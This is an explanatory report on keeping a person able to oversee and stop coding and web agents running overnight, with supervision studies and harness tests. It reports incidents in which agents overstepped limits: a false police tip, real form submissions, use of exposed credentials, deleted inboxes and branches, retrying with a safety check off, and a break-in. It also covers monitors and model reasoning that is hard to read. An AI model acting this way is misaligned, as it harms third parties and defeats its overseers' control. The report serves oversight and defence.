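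In one task, an agent wrote code to total a customer's charges. The code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and the supplied example didn't reveal this. A person could find the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with usable results, or 39 percent. Most of them did check the code, but many checks went wrong at a later stage:

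| How far the person got | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by reading and editing the code directly. In five tasks, the person misread evidence that was on screen.

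Participants' confidence did not predict their success. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, since they averaged 10.8 minutes when they noticed the defect and 5.8 when they didn't. After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, their success rate rose from 28 to 51 percent, but their confidence hardly changed.

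A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 results came from only six people, so they suggest that the effect may fade quickly but don't reliably measure how fast.

The overall rate also depends on which defects the researchers chose, because success ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another. Some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But each task was a single function, whereas the shop's owner would have to review changes to 23 files first thing in the morning.

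### What plans, summaries and traces add

A trace lists the agent's steps, often with explanations and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of traces, each with 12 technology company employees. In the first, people used Magentic-UI for tasks such as comparing aquarium passes with daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it. Only half the people whose agent did this noticed.

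The second study compared three ways of presenting finished work. A flowchart showed the process, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a checklist showed which requirements the agent had met and what it had assumed. People recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process had looked reasonable.

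The third study added an improved checklist to the full trace. People judged 77 percent of answers correctly with it and 73 percent without it, but with 12 participants, that difference is too small to show a benefit. They found errors in about 230 seconds instead of 271, though this could also be chance. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the green check marks caused this increase, since they appeared whenever the agent's trace recorded a requirement as met, even if the agent hadn't met it.

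An owner who reads only the closing message gets much less information than the full log contains. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such messages with the logs from a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. The messages mentioned about one action in eleven, and a model that read only the message could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the log.

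The low share isn't a fault in itself, because a good summary has to leave out most actions. It is less reassuring that the reports covered no more in sessions that a person later had to correct. Reports also resembled the agent's stated plan more closely the further the agent had departed from it. An owner who approves a plan at 21:30 and reads the report at 07:00 may therefore believe the agent followed the plan in the very cases where it didn't.

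Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review, so it helps to measure review as well as accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76 percent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent.

### Attention across several agents

Supervising even one agent can divide a person's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents that operate websites. Half of the screen showed the agent's plan, and the other half showed its live actions. People concentrated on interpreting the agent and were more likely to miss manipulative elements of the website, such as a preselected option.

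Developers increasingly start another agent while one is working. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly did this, most often with three sessions at once. Some forgot what they had asked each agent to do. Others returned to a session and found the agent had been waiting for an answer.

If each agent needs an answer every 20 minutes and each answer takes 4 minutes, three agents take up 36 minutes of the supervisor's hour. Five take up the whole hour, leaving no time to review anything. Time spent remembering what each agent was doing would further reduce the number of agents one person can supervise.

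To reduce this burden, Long and colleagues built a tool that plans which tasks can run together, keeps a summary of each session and marks agents that need attention. Sixteen company researchers and engineers worked for 20 minutes with the tool and 20 minutes without it on comparable six-task projects.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
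| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |

Throughput rose by 63 percent, and people reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They also didn't have to review any code, so the experiment can't show whether they would have caught more errors or fewer. The tool reliably helps people find the agent that needs an answer, but that doesn't mean it helps them judge the agent's work.

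Long and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 94 percent of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56 percent accepted the malicious code, so a supervisor may not take a problem seriously even when a dashboard flags it.

### Reading the model's reasoning

A supervisor who can't follow every action might instead read the model's reasoning for signs of a bad decision before it takes effect. But only 11.5 percent of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analyzed contained any separate reasoning text, and the median passage was 40 characters long. Salerno and colleagues report that even when a tool displayed such reasoning, software practitioners didn't always find it easy to use.

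In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, drew partly on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might deteriorate. In December 2026, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. It concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace reading the models' reasoning.

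A clean reasoning log is weak evidence that the shop's agent considered the refund records and found no problem, because the agent may have reached a decision without writing about it. The owner learns more from a test that opens an old refund than from a missing log entry.

### Approving, intervening and owning the plan

Anthropic argues from its February data that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. It warns policymakers that requiring such approval would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft similarly argued in a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person.

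One objection is that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in a 1983 paper that Dissanayake and colleagues cite. Another objection, from the tianpan.co essay on the "inverted agent", is that a user who is accountable for the result should write the plan.

Anthropic's evidence about approvals is strong, since most people in its planted-command test let the dangerous command through. Its evidence that experienced users supervise well is much weaker, because the interruption rate measures how often people step in, not how often they notice a problem. In the Python experiment, people who often delegated work to agents were no better at fixing hidden defects than people who rarely did. Programming skill made more difference. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects,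 intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Practice with agents doesn't seem to replace knowledge of the work, although the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

To intervene, a supervisor also has to be there in time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action, the person is notified of the action but can't control it. The owner is asleep at 01:10, so a standing rule that holds the database command protects the refund records better than the right to press Stop.

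As critics argue, knowledge matters when work goes wrong. In Anthropic's June data, 15 percent of the sessions that hit trouble with expert users ended in verified success, compared with 4 percent of those with novices. Novices also gave up more often. An interviewee in Dissanayake and colleagues' study said their coding was "getting rusty", which is a reason to study whether supervising agents erodes skill. Neither study shows that it does, because neither followed the same people over time.

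The knowledge also doesn't have to be about code. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. Anthropic measured expertise by how well someone understood the task, so an accountant with no programming experience could count as an expert on a script for reconciling accounts. Similarly, the shop's owner might be unable to judge the new library's code but still know what customers and the accountant expect from a refund record.

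This favors having the owner control the plan wherever it affects refunds, but approving the plan isn't enough. People in the trace studies accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, and agents' reports can end up describing the plan instead of what the agents did. The owner should make the refund decision before 22:00, keep the approval rule for stored payment data in force overnight, and open a few old refunds at 07:00 before reading the agent's summary.

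### When the agent frames the question

When the agent starts an exchange, it also influences what the person gets to decide. In over a third of the stops in Anthropic's sample, Claude offered a choice between approaches, so the person chose from a list the model had written.

Wording can even change the person's role. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that is writing an economic report. At level 3, it might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4, it has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks the user to confirm. The shop's agent could likewise ask about refunds in two ways:

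```
A. What must staff still be able to do with refunds made before
   the move?

B. The new library uses a simpler refund format. Convert the old
   table to match? (Recommended)
```

Question A asks the owner for a requirement, while B asks for permission to carry out a decision the model has already made. Everything in B is true, but an owner could press "Yes" without learning that the old records would become unreadable. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) observes that a person in the loop isn't a meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence. A harness can reduce this risk by requiring every option to state what it would make impossible and whether anyone could undo it.

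The person also needs a way to change the proposal. Some participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to suggest an alternative, not just accept or reject an action. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's service for building agents lets a person either confirm an action or take back control and change its details before it runs.

If several people can answer, the agent may also choose whom to ask. Suppose the shop has an accountant and a freelance developer. The developer might approve the conversion because it simplifies the code, while the accountant might refuse because the shop needs the records. If the agent asks only the developer, it gets a sincere answer from someone who shouldn't be making the decision. Headlong's agent Audel messaged colleagues without being asked, which shows that an agent can start such exchanges with several people.

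The owner can settle this in advance:

```
Stored refunds, tax and record keeping:  owner, then accountant
Code structure and library versions:     freelance developer
Do not take a refused question to someone else. Show each person
any earlier answers to the same question.
```

The last rule prevents an agent from asking again after each refusal until somebody agrees. An agent could do this without any hidden motive, because it still needs an answer to finish. Feng and colleagues also raise the more worrying possibility that a misaligned agent (one whose goals conflict with the user's) could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions. They leave open how to detect this.

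Rules about wording and recipients apply only to questions the agent asks. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether a monitor can find consequential choices an agent never raised with its user. The monitor must also point to the evidence in the log. For the shop, such a monitor would need to find the edit that dropped the old refund format and tell the owner about it before the new code went live.

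## What goes wrong when an agent continues instead of asking

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published a set of cases in which Claude models had made consequential choices without raising them with anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and getting around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and calls most of the behavior "persistence". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes Anthropic's definition of persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction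 instead of stopping".

### A false tip to the police

The best-known case doesn't fit that definition well. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was working through an automated test in which it made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and performed them. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. The model wrote in the tip form, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," and placed the sighting near a street the page mentioned. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page described no suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

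The right place for an approval request was just before the submission, but no rule required one. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out form submissions. The model probably wouldn't have asked a question either. Anthropic concludes from the transcript that Claude was producing example content rather than trying to deceive anyone, though it says further analysis could change that view.

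The police site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Detection took 72 of the 81 days, so faster reporting alone would have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

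Anthropic ended the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behavior. An earlier cutoff had covered only some high-risk and cybersecurity evaluations. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that, on the same day, US officials announced that AI companies must notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models.

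### Real forms and paid data

Other cases began with an obstacle that the model could have reported. Anthropic asked an unreleased research model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real government site and submitted the real form without asking whether to stop. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that this happened several times in the same evaluation.

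In a different evaluation, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission. It submitted several times anyway because it expected one more confirmation page. It had no reason to ask because it didn't realize it was making the final click. A harness that held every submission to an outside site would have caught both mistakes.

In one evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 had to identify the location in a photograph and tried to use a local government's property map, but it could not click through the site normally. It found access credentials exposed by the site and used them to get the data directly, although the data normally costs money. It did much the same with a state agency's database while working for an Anthropic researcher. The model should have asked when the normal route ended and the choice was between paying, finding another source and giving up. But the state agency's site gave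 a credential to every visitor, so the model may not have realized there was anything to ask about.

Search Engine Journal reports that many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Anthropic is now fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions. It has also dropped some public evaluations, taken others offline and restricted what Claude can do with its web tools. Anthropic tested its new preventive measures on the cases, which it had found in records of earlier runs, and the measures blocked every one. This is a fairly weak test because Anthropic already knew the cases. Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products, so anyone who leaves Claude running overnight still needs their own rules about forms and credentials.

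### Vague requests and failed checks

Milder versions of this happen in ordinary coding work. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it gave several examples adapted from its internal incident log. The last column below adds a question the agent could have asked.

| What happened first | What the agent did | What it could have asked |
|---|---|---|
| A user asked it to "clean up old branches" | Listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern | "Only the branches on your computer, or the shared ones too?" |
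| A user said "cancel my job" | Chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | "Is this job yours?" |
| A login failed partway through a task | Searched settings for other credentials | "This login doesn't work. Which one may I use?" |
| A safety check failed before a deployment | Tried again with the check turned off | "The check failed. Should I fix the cause or wait?" |

The log also includes attempts to run migrations against a production database, which is close to what the shop's agent might do at 01:10.

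The requests about branches and jobs each had more than one reasonable interpretation, and the agent picked one. It could have discovered the ambiguity with a quick check, such as looking up who owned the job. The agent had nothing to interpret in the cases of the failed login and the failed check, because something had already stopped it.

Anthropic doesn't explain how each example was discovered. For its test of real overeager actions, it used sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person generally had to notice the problem. Anthropic responded by building auto mode, with an action classifier designed to block everything in the table, though it still misses some overeager actions.

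### An inbox and a lost instruction

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. After testing the agent for weeks on a toy inbox, Yue had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in a real one, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent should have listed its suggestions and waited.

An OpenClaw agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails belonging to Yue, Meta's AI Alignment director. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes a screenshot in which the agent called its next step the "nuclear option", which meant trashing everything from before February 15 that was not on its keep list. Yue saw this and sent messages from a phone telling the agent to stop, but it continued until Yue ran to the computer and killed the processes. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes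 the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* adds that readers later told Yue that a plain "stop" triggers a built-in command. Yue's messages were worded differently, so the model may have received them only as more text to consider.

Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction and that the summary lost the instruction. This is plausible, since summaries do lose such instructions. But Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that when Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered the rule, it replied "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". If that were accurate, compaction couldn't have been the cause.

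The agent's reply is poor evidence of whether the summary had dropped the rule. Yue's question repeated the rule, so the model would probably have apologized in much the same words either way. The last request that the harness sent before the first deletion would show whether the model still had the rule. Yue had also removed the instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files beforehand, but wasn't sure of having found them all.

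After the incident, the agent wrote a rule into its memory file that it must show the plan and get explicit approval before any bulk operation. A harness that required approval for bulk deletions would protect the inbox even if the model ignored the rule.

### A task that the model could not leave

An agent may also try to stop and find that it can't. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes a January 2026 cybersecurity exercise in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into a purpose-built target. The model accidentally broke the target, which made the task impossible. It tried eight times to exit, but the exit did not work, and it looked for other ways to finish. It had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. It broke into a machine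 belonging to an outside organization and viewed one person's personal information there.

The natural time for the model to ask a question was at the first of those eight attempts. A working exit, or a message to a researcher, would probably have prevented the break-in. The model was much less likely to ask about the machine itself, since only 1 percent of its blocks of reasoning considered that the machine might belong to an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned the model later, it answered 79 percent of the time that the machine was a target built for the exercise, and the rest of the time that it was a real machine but still part of the exercise.

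Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three other break-ins but missed this case. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which evaluates AI models. The company is less concerned about this incident than about the other three because the model tried to abandon the task before doing any harm.

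Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would now stop a run like the one in January, but only after the model had tried something dangerous. Models also need a way to report that they are stuck on an impossible task.

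### Five causes and their signs in a log

Five causes explain most of these cases, and each leaves a different sign in a log. The Cursor agent whose overnight questions came back marked as skipped is a good example of questions that nobody saw, though none of the incidents above clearly involved this problem.

| Cause | Example | Sign in the log |
|---|---|---|
| No way to ask | The exercise with no working exit | Several attempts to stop or to address a person, each followed by more work |
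| A question that nobody saw | Cursor's overnight questions | A question, a result that no person sent, then work that depends on the answer |
| A lost instruction | Yue's inbox, probably | A rule in an early message that is missing from the last request before the action |
| A goal that rewarded finishing | The practice government form | An unresolved failure, a change of method, then a report of success |
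| A refusal treated as an obstacle | The deployment check | A refused or failed call, then another call with the same effect |

Most of these signs are in the order of the entries, so a reviewer could miss them by judging each entry separately. Suppose the shop's log contains these lines:

```
01:10:04  call 288  convert refund table        refused by owner's rule
01:10:31  call 289  search for other logins     done
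01:11:12  call 290  run new maintenance script  done
```

The script could be routine, but it ran right after a refusal and a search for credentials, so the owner should find out what it did. The owner can read the five calls after each refusal instead of the whole log. For a night with 2,000 actions and 12 refusals, that is at most 60 lines.

An instruction lost in compaction is harder to find. The full conversation still contains it, so the log won't show the loss unless the harness also saves what it sent to the model after compaction. Similarly, with Claude Code's 60-second timer, a reviewer would need to see that the "answer" came from the harness.

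The pressure to finish a task can come from the model's training, so it may not appear in the log. In its report on the break-ins, Anthropic calls one recurring problem "recklessness", meaning that the model was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The stopping condition can add to this pressure, but the log will show each time the evaluator sent the agent back to work after the agent asked a question.

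Several causes can also act together. The model in the January exercise had no working exit, and it also kept pursuing the goal. Fixing the exit might have been enough that time, but a model that pursues a goal too hard could ignore a working exit.

Even a complete log shows what an agent did more clearly than why it did it. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring its actions. If the model was confused, perhaps because it was trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for approval should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it would get around the filter, and the company would need stronger and more expensive measures.

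Researchers can separate such explanations by changing one circumstance at a time. For example, if an AI deletes important messages less often when it is told that people are monitoring it, its decision probably depends on whether anyone would notice. The UK AI Security Institute did this with 12 circumstances in 11 test environments, over more than 600,000 runs. An incident happens once, in one set of circumstances, so investigators have to recreate it before they can test explanations this way.

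### How often it happens, and when a question would not help

These incidents don't show how often agents continue when they should ask. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four break-ins and nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million is less reassuring than it sounds, because fewer than 2 percent of the transcripts showed signs of internet access and the result covers only cases about as serious as a break-in. Anthropic announced the result on September 9 and discovered the false police tip 19 days later.

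Other counts have similar problems. KRDO, a US news station, reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 cybersecurity challenges in which it deliberately gave the models internet access. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations, though there was no evidence of real-world harm. That would be about 8 percent of runs if the institute ran each challenge once, but under 1 percent if it ran each one ten times. Either way, hacking exercises are a poor guide to how an agent behaves while moving a shop to a new payment library.

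Companies have little reason to publish runs in which an agent asked and someone answered, or guessed and happened to be right, so a builder who wants a failure rate has to measure it on their own system. The published incidents are still useful for finding weak points in a harness.

A better question tool would have helped more when the model had met an obstacle it could report, as it did when the practice form failed to load, the login stopped working or the exercise became impossible. Haiku 4.5 apparently had no question to ask when it submitted the police tip, and the same may be true of the agent that deleted the shared branches. In the four break-ins, according to Anthropic, Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, which removed the doubt that would have led it to ask.

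In such cases the harness has to intervene based on what the action does, regardless of how certain the model is. The rule also has to cover actions that nobody thought to prohibit. The instructions in the Philadelphia test prohibited five kinds of action, and the model did something that wasn't on the list. A harness that required a person's permission to send anything to an outside site would have stopped the tip, and Anthropic would have lost one example task.

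## Checking that a person can still intervene

A rule that holds outgoing messages or database changes for approval protects the shop only if the harness enforces it. The owner can check this before 22:00 on a copy of the shop with no real customers, using the same permission mode, sandbox and launch method as the overnight run. The mode matters because a harness can pass its tests in one mode and fail in another. Joshi's harness, Crewroom, can run in two ways, and Joshi found 32 recorded baselines and six test files failing for one of them, while every test that ran by default passed.

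Most of the tests below come from Joshi's November 2026 study of 30 harness decisions. For each decision, Joshi lists the options and their drawbacks, a testable rule, the cases that tend to break the rule, and a test. The rules have 83 clauses. Joshi's own tests supported 56 of them, another 12 rested on reasoning or partial evidence, and the other 15 were unresolved or false in Crewroom.

Joshi's self-assessment of Crewroom, with 11 items held, 14 failed and five untested, used a strict scoring rule. One counterexample was enough to fail an item, and some counted against two items, so the 14 failures rest on 12 distinct observations. The six tests an owner needs most correspond to these items:

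| Test | What should happen | Crewroom |
|---|---|---|
| Press Stop during a command | The command ends, and the record is true | Failed |
| Leave a question unanswered | Nobody but the owner answers it | Not tested |
| Let a timer start a turn that needs approval | The harness refuses at once | Held |
| Force several summaries | The owner's rules come back | Not tested |
| Kill the process in mid-action | The log shows that the outcome is unknown | Held |
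| Reach the spending limit | The run stops and gives the reason | Held |

Joshi wrote the checklist, built the product and did the scoring, with no second rater. The runs used scripted replies instead of a real model, in a mode that takes one prompt and prints a result. Joshi ran most scenarios only once. Neither Crewroom nor the test tools are public, so nobody else can repeat the work. I trust the failures more than the passes, because a builder has little reason to invent failures in their own product. But the results don't show how common such failures are elsewhere.

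### Pressing Stop during a command

The owner can ask the agent to run this harmless command, which writes the time to a file every second for a minute:

```
for i in $(seq 60); do date >> ticks.txt; sleep 1; done
```

The owner should let the command finish once to confirm that the file fills up. They should then delete the file, run the command again, press Stop after about four seconds, wait two minutes and open the file. The last line gives the time of the last effect.

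Joshi ran a similar test with a 30-second command, interrupting it with Ctrl-C after four seconds. In all three trials, Crewroom immediately reported the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and took full effect. Crewroom waited for it to finish, then exited after about 30 seconds with the code that normally means success. Crewroom sent no new request to the model after the Stop, so a test that checked only whether new work started would have passed. In a single trial, a Stop while the model was still writing its reply took effect at once.

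The false report could do as much harm as the delay. If the command had been converting the refund table, the owner would have read "aborted" and assumed the old records were safe. Crewroom similarly reported a timeout for a command with a three-second limit, but the command finished anyway and held up the turn for 45 seconds.

Stop is also worth testing while an approval request is open or while the harness is waiting to retry a lost connection. Joshi describes a bug that leaves the approval request on screen after a Stop, so a late click on "Allow" still runs the command.

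Three clean stops are weak evidence that Stop works reliably. If Stop fails in a share *f* of cases, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Even at a failure rate of 63 percent, all three trials would succeed about 5 percent of the time, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. With 30 trials, a failure rate of about 10 percent gives the same chance of seeing no failures. Joshi therefore repeated two of the Stop tests 30 times to catch problems that depend on timing. Another Stop test failed once in ten runs, and Joshi never found the cause.

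### Unanswered questions and timers

In the second test, the owner has the agent ask a question through its question tool, then leaves the question unanswered for as long as they will actually be away. Afterwards, the question should still be open, or the log should clearly record that nobody answered.

Next, the owner can press Stop while a question is open and then try to answer it. The harness should reject the late answer and tell the model that nobody refused. The owner can also test a restart with a question open. Joshi describes a failure in which the closing process answers the request with "cancel" and the model takes this for the owner's refusal. Joshi's own test of what the model receives after a restart was failing. The self-assessment covered none of this because the mode it used has no approval requests.

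For the third test, the owner types an ordinary message and then has a timer start a turn in the same chat. The typed message matters because some harnesses treat a chat as watched once a person has written in it. The timed turn should request something on the "ask" list, such as uploading code, and the harness should refuse immediately and report that nobody is there. If the command runs, the turn had the owner's authority. A second timed turn could try to add an "allow" rule, which the harness should also refuse.

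Crewroom immediately refused every such request. But nobody was available to answer in any of those runs, so they don't show whether Crewroom can tell, within the same chat, which turns someone is watching.

### Summaries, crashes and spending limits

Before forcing compaction, the owner puts one rule in the main instruction file, types another into the chat and gives a third by clicking an answer. After three rounds, all three rules should still be in the request that the harness sends to the model. If the harness can't show that request, the owner can test each rule by asking for something harmless that it forbids. Pasting in a very long text at the start also helps, because one huge message can use up the space that a harness reserves for the person's own words.

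A pass may only mean that the model happened to write a good summary. Joshi's test avoids this with a fake summarizer designed to lose information, so any rule that survives must have come from the harness. In the self-assessment, Crewroom produced a summary when the context was too long, but Joshi did not check what survived.

For the crash test, the owner runs the ticking command again, kills the harness after four seconds and restarts it. The ticks should stop, and the agent should check what happened before repeating anything. Crewroom passed in 3 of 3 trials, so killing the program ended the command every time, while pressing Stop never did. In an emergency, the owner of such a harness would be better off killing it than pressing Stop, although Joshi saw commands outlive a crash in other products. The owner should also press Stop and then restart the harness, to confirm that it doesn't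 resume the work.

The last test needs a small spending cap, perhaps one dollar, and a task with no natural end. The harness should stop the run at the cap or just after it and report why. A harness that checks the budget only after each reply can exceed the cap while tools are running. Crewroom stopped properly and refused to start a capped run on a model for which it had no price. However, Joshi notes that some background calls, including those that check commands, aren't included in any task's cost, so it's worth comparing the harness's total with the provider's bill.

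### What the code shows

Tests reach only the situations someone thought to create. Joshi counted 62 places in Crewroom's main function where the code leaves or restarts part of the loop. A set of 65 recorded scenarios reached only 16 of them, and adding 150 scripted faults helped reach the rest.

Someone with access to the code can look for such paths directly. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) scored agents without running them, using only their orchestration code, the part of the program that connects the model to tools and people. They rated ten applications built on AutoGen, an open-source framework, as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. The last column shows agreement among the three raters, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

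| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which actions the agent can take | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| How far its environment confines it | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Whether its interactions have a limit | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| How often it consults a person | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| How well a person can see its work | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

The score for consulting a person depends largely on one setting, which can be "always", "terminate" (the agent continues until someone ends the run) or "never". Seven applications got the highest autonomy score. Reading the code also showed that one application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that keeps generated code inside a container. An ordinary test run might have missed this, because the agent might never have tried to reach anything outside the container.

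Reading the code is especially useful for finding timers. In July, Claude Code's question tool stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds, but a tester who always answered within 30 seconds would never have discovered this.

But a score may not reflect how settings work together. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" consult a person would get the lowest autonomy score, even though it can continue without an answer after a delay if the developer has also supplied an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues also found it hard to compare an agent that needs approval for every mouse click with one that needs it only after trying several tools.

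Reading the code also can't replace the Stop test, because a reviewer could find the lines that abort a command and reasonably but wrongly conclude that they work. I would use the code to list the timeouts, limits and exits, then run the harness to see whether they behave as written.

### Auditing the overnight run

The same checks continue after a real run, using the log. Suppose the shop's harness closes each question after 15 minutes and lets the model decide. The owner finds six questions in the morning:

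| Asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22:10 | Show prices with or without tax? | Answered after 2 minutes |
| 22:31 | Keep the old discount codes? | Answered after 6 minutes |
| 23:10 | Must old refunds stay readable? | Expired, and the agent converted the table |
| 00:50 | Which date format on receipts? | Expired, and the agent chose one |
| 02:30 | No test card. Skip that test? | Expired, and the agent skipped it |
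| 04:15 | Uninstall the old library? | Expired, and the agent removed it |

Four of the six questions expired, leaving the agent to make two thirds of these decisions itself. That share includes only the decisions the agent asked about. If the owner reviews the code and finds two more decisions that the agent made without asking, the agent made six of eight, or 75 percent. An agent that never asked would have no expired questions, so the share means little without such a review.

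Time to answer can mislead in a similar way if it counts only the questions that were answered. The owner answered two of the six questions, taking four minutes on average. The other four waited 15 minutes and got no answer, so the median for all six is more than 15 minutes.

The log also shows that the agent took two irreversible actions during unwatched turns. It emailed the customers, which the owner had authorized in advance, and converted the refund table without a backup, which nobody had authorized. In the Stop test the evening before, the last tick came 26 seconds after the harness reported that it had stopped.

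| Figure | Result | Does it block the next run? |
|---|---|---|
| Time from Stop to the last effect | 26 seconds | Yes, because the harness had already reported a stop |
| Irreversible actions taken unwatched | 2, one of them unauthorized | Yes, because of the unauthorized one |
| Reserved decisions made by timeout | 1, about refunds | Yes |
| Questions that expired | 4 of 6 | Not by itself |
| Median time to answer | Over 15 minutes | No |

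These thresholds are my judgment, since no standard sets them. The three blocking figures show that a control failed or that the agent made a decision the owner had reserved. To clear them, the owner must change the harness, for example by adding a hook that protects the refund table, and rerun the failed test. The expired questions about dates and test cards are easy to correct in the morning, and slow answers are expected when the person is asleep.

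### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of that rule. People must be able to monitor a system, override or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure so that it halts "in a safe state". The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

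The ticking command can't test whether the harness leaves the shop in a safe state when it stops. A harness that stopped instantly could still leave half the refund table in the old format and half in the new one. The owner should therefore also stop a trial conversion on the copy and check that the shop still works.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, which include AI in certain regulated products listed in the Act's Annex I and systems for the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as recruitment. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category, so these duties apply to an agent only if it qualifies as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and agentic systems are assessed as a whole. An agent sold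 for screening job applicants would probably fall under Article 14, while one that moves a shop to a new payment library probably would not, even if both used the same harness.

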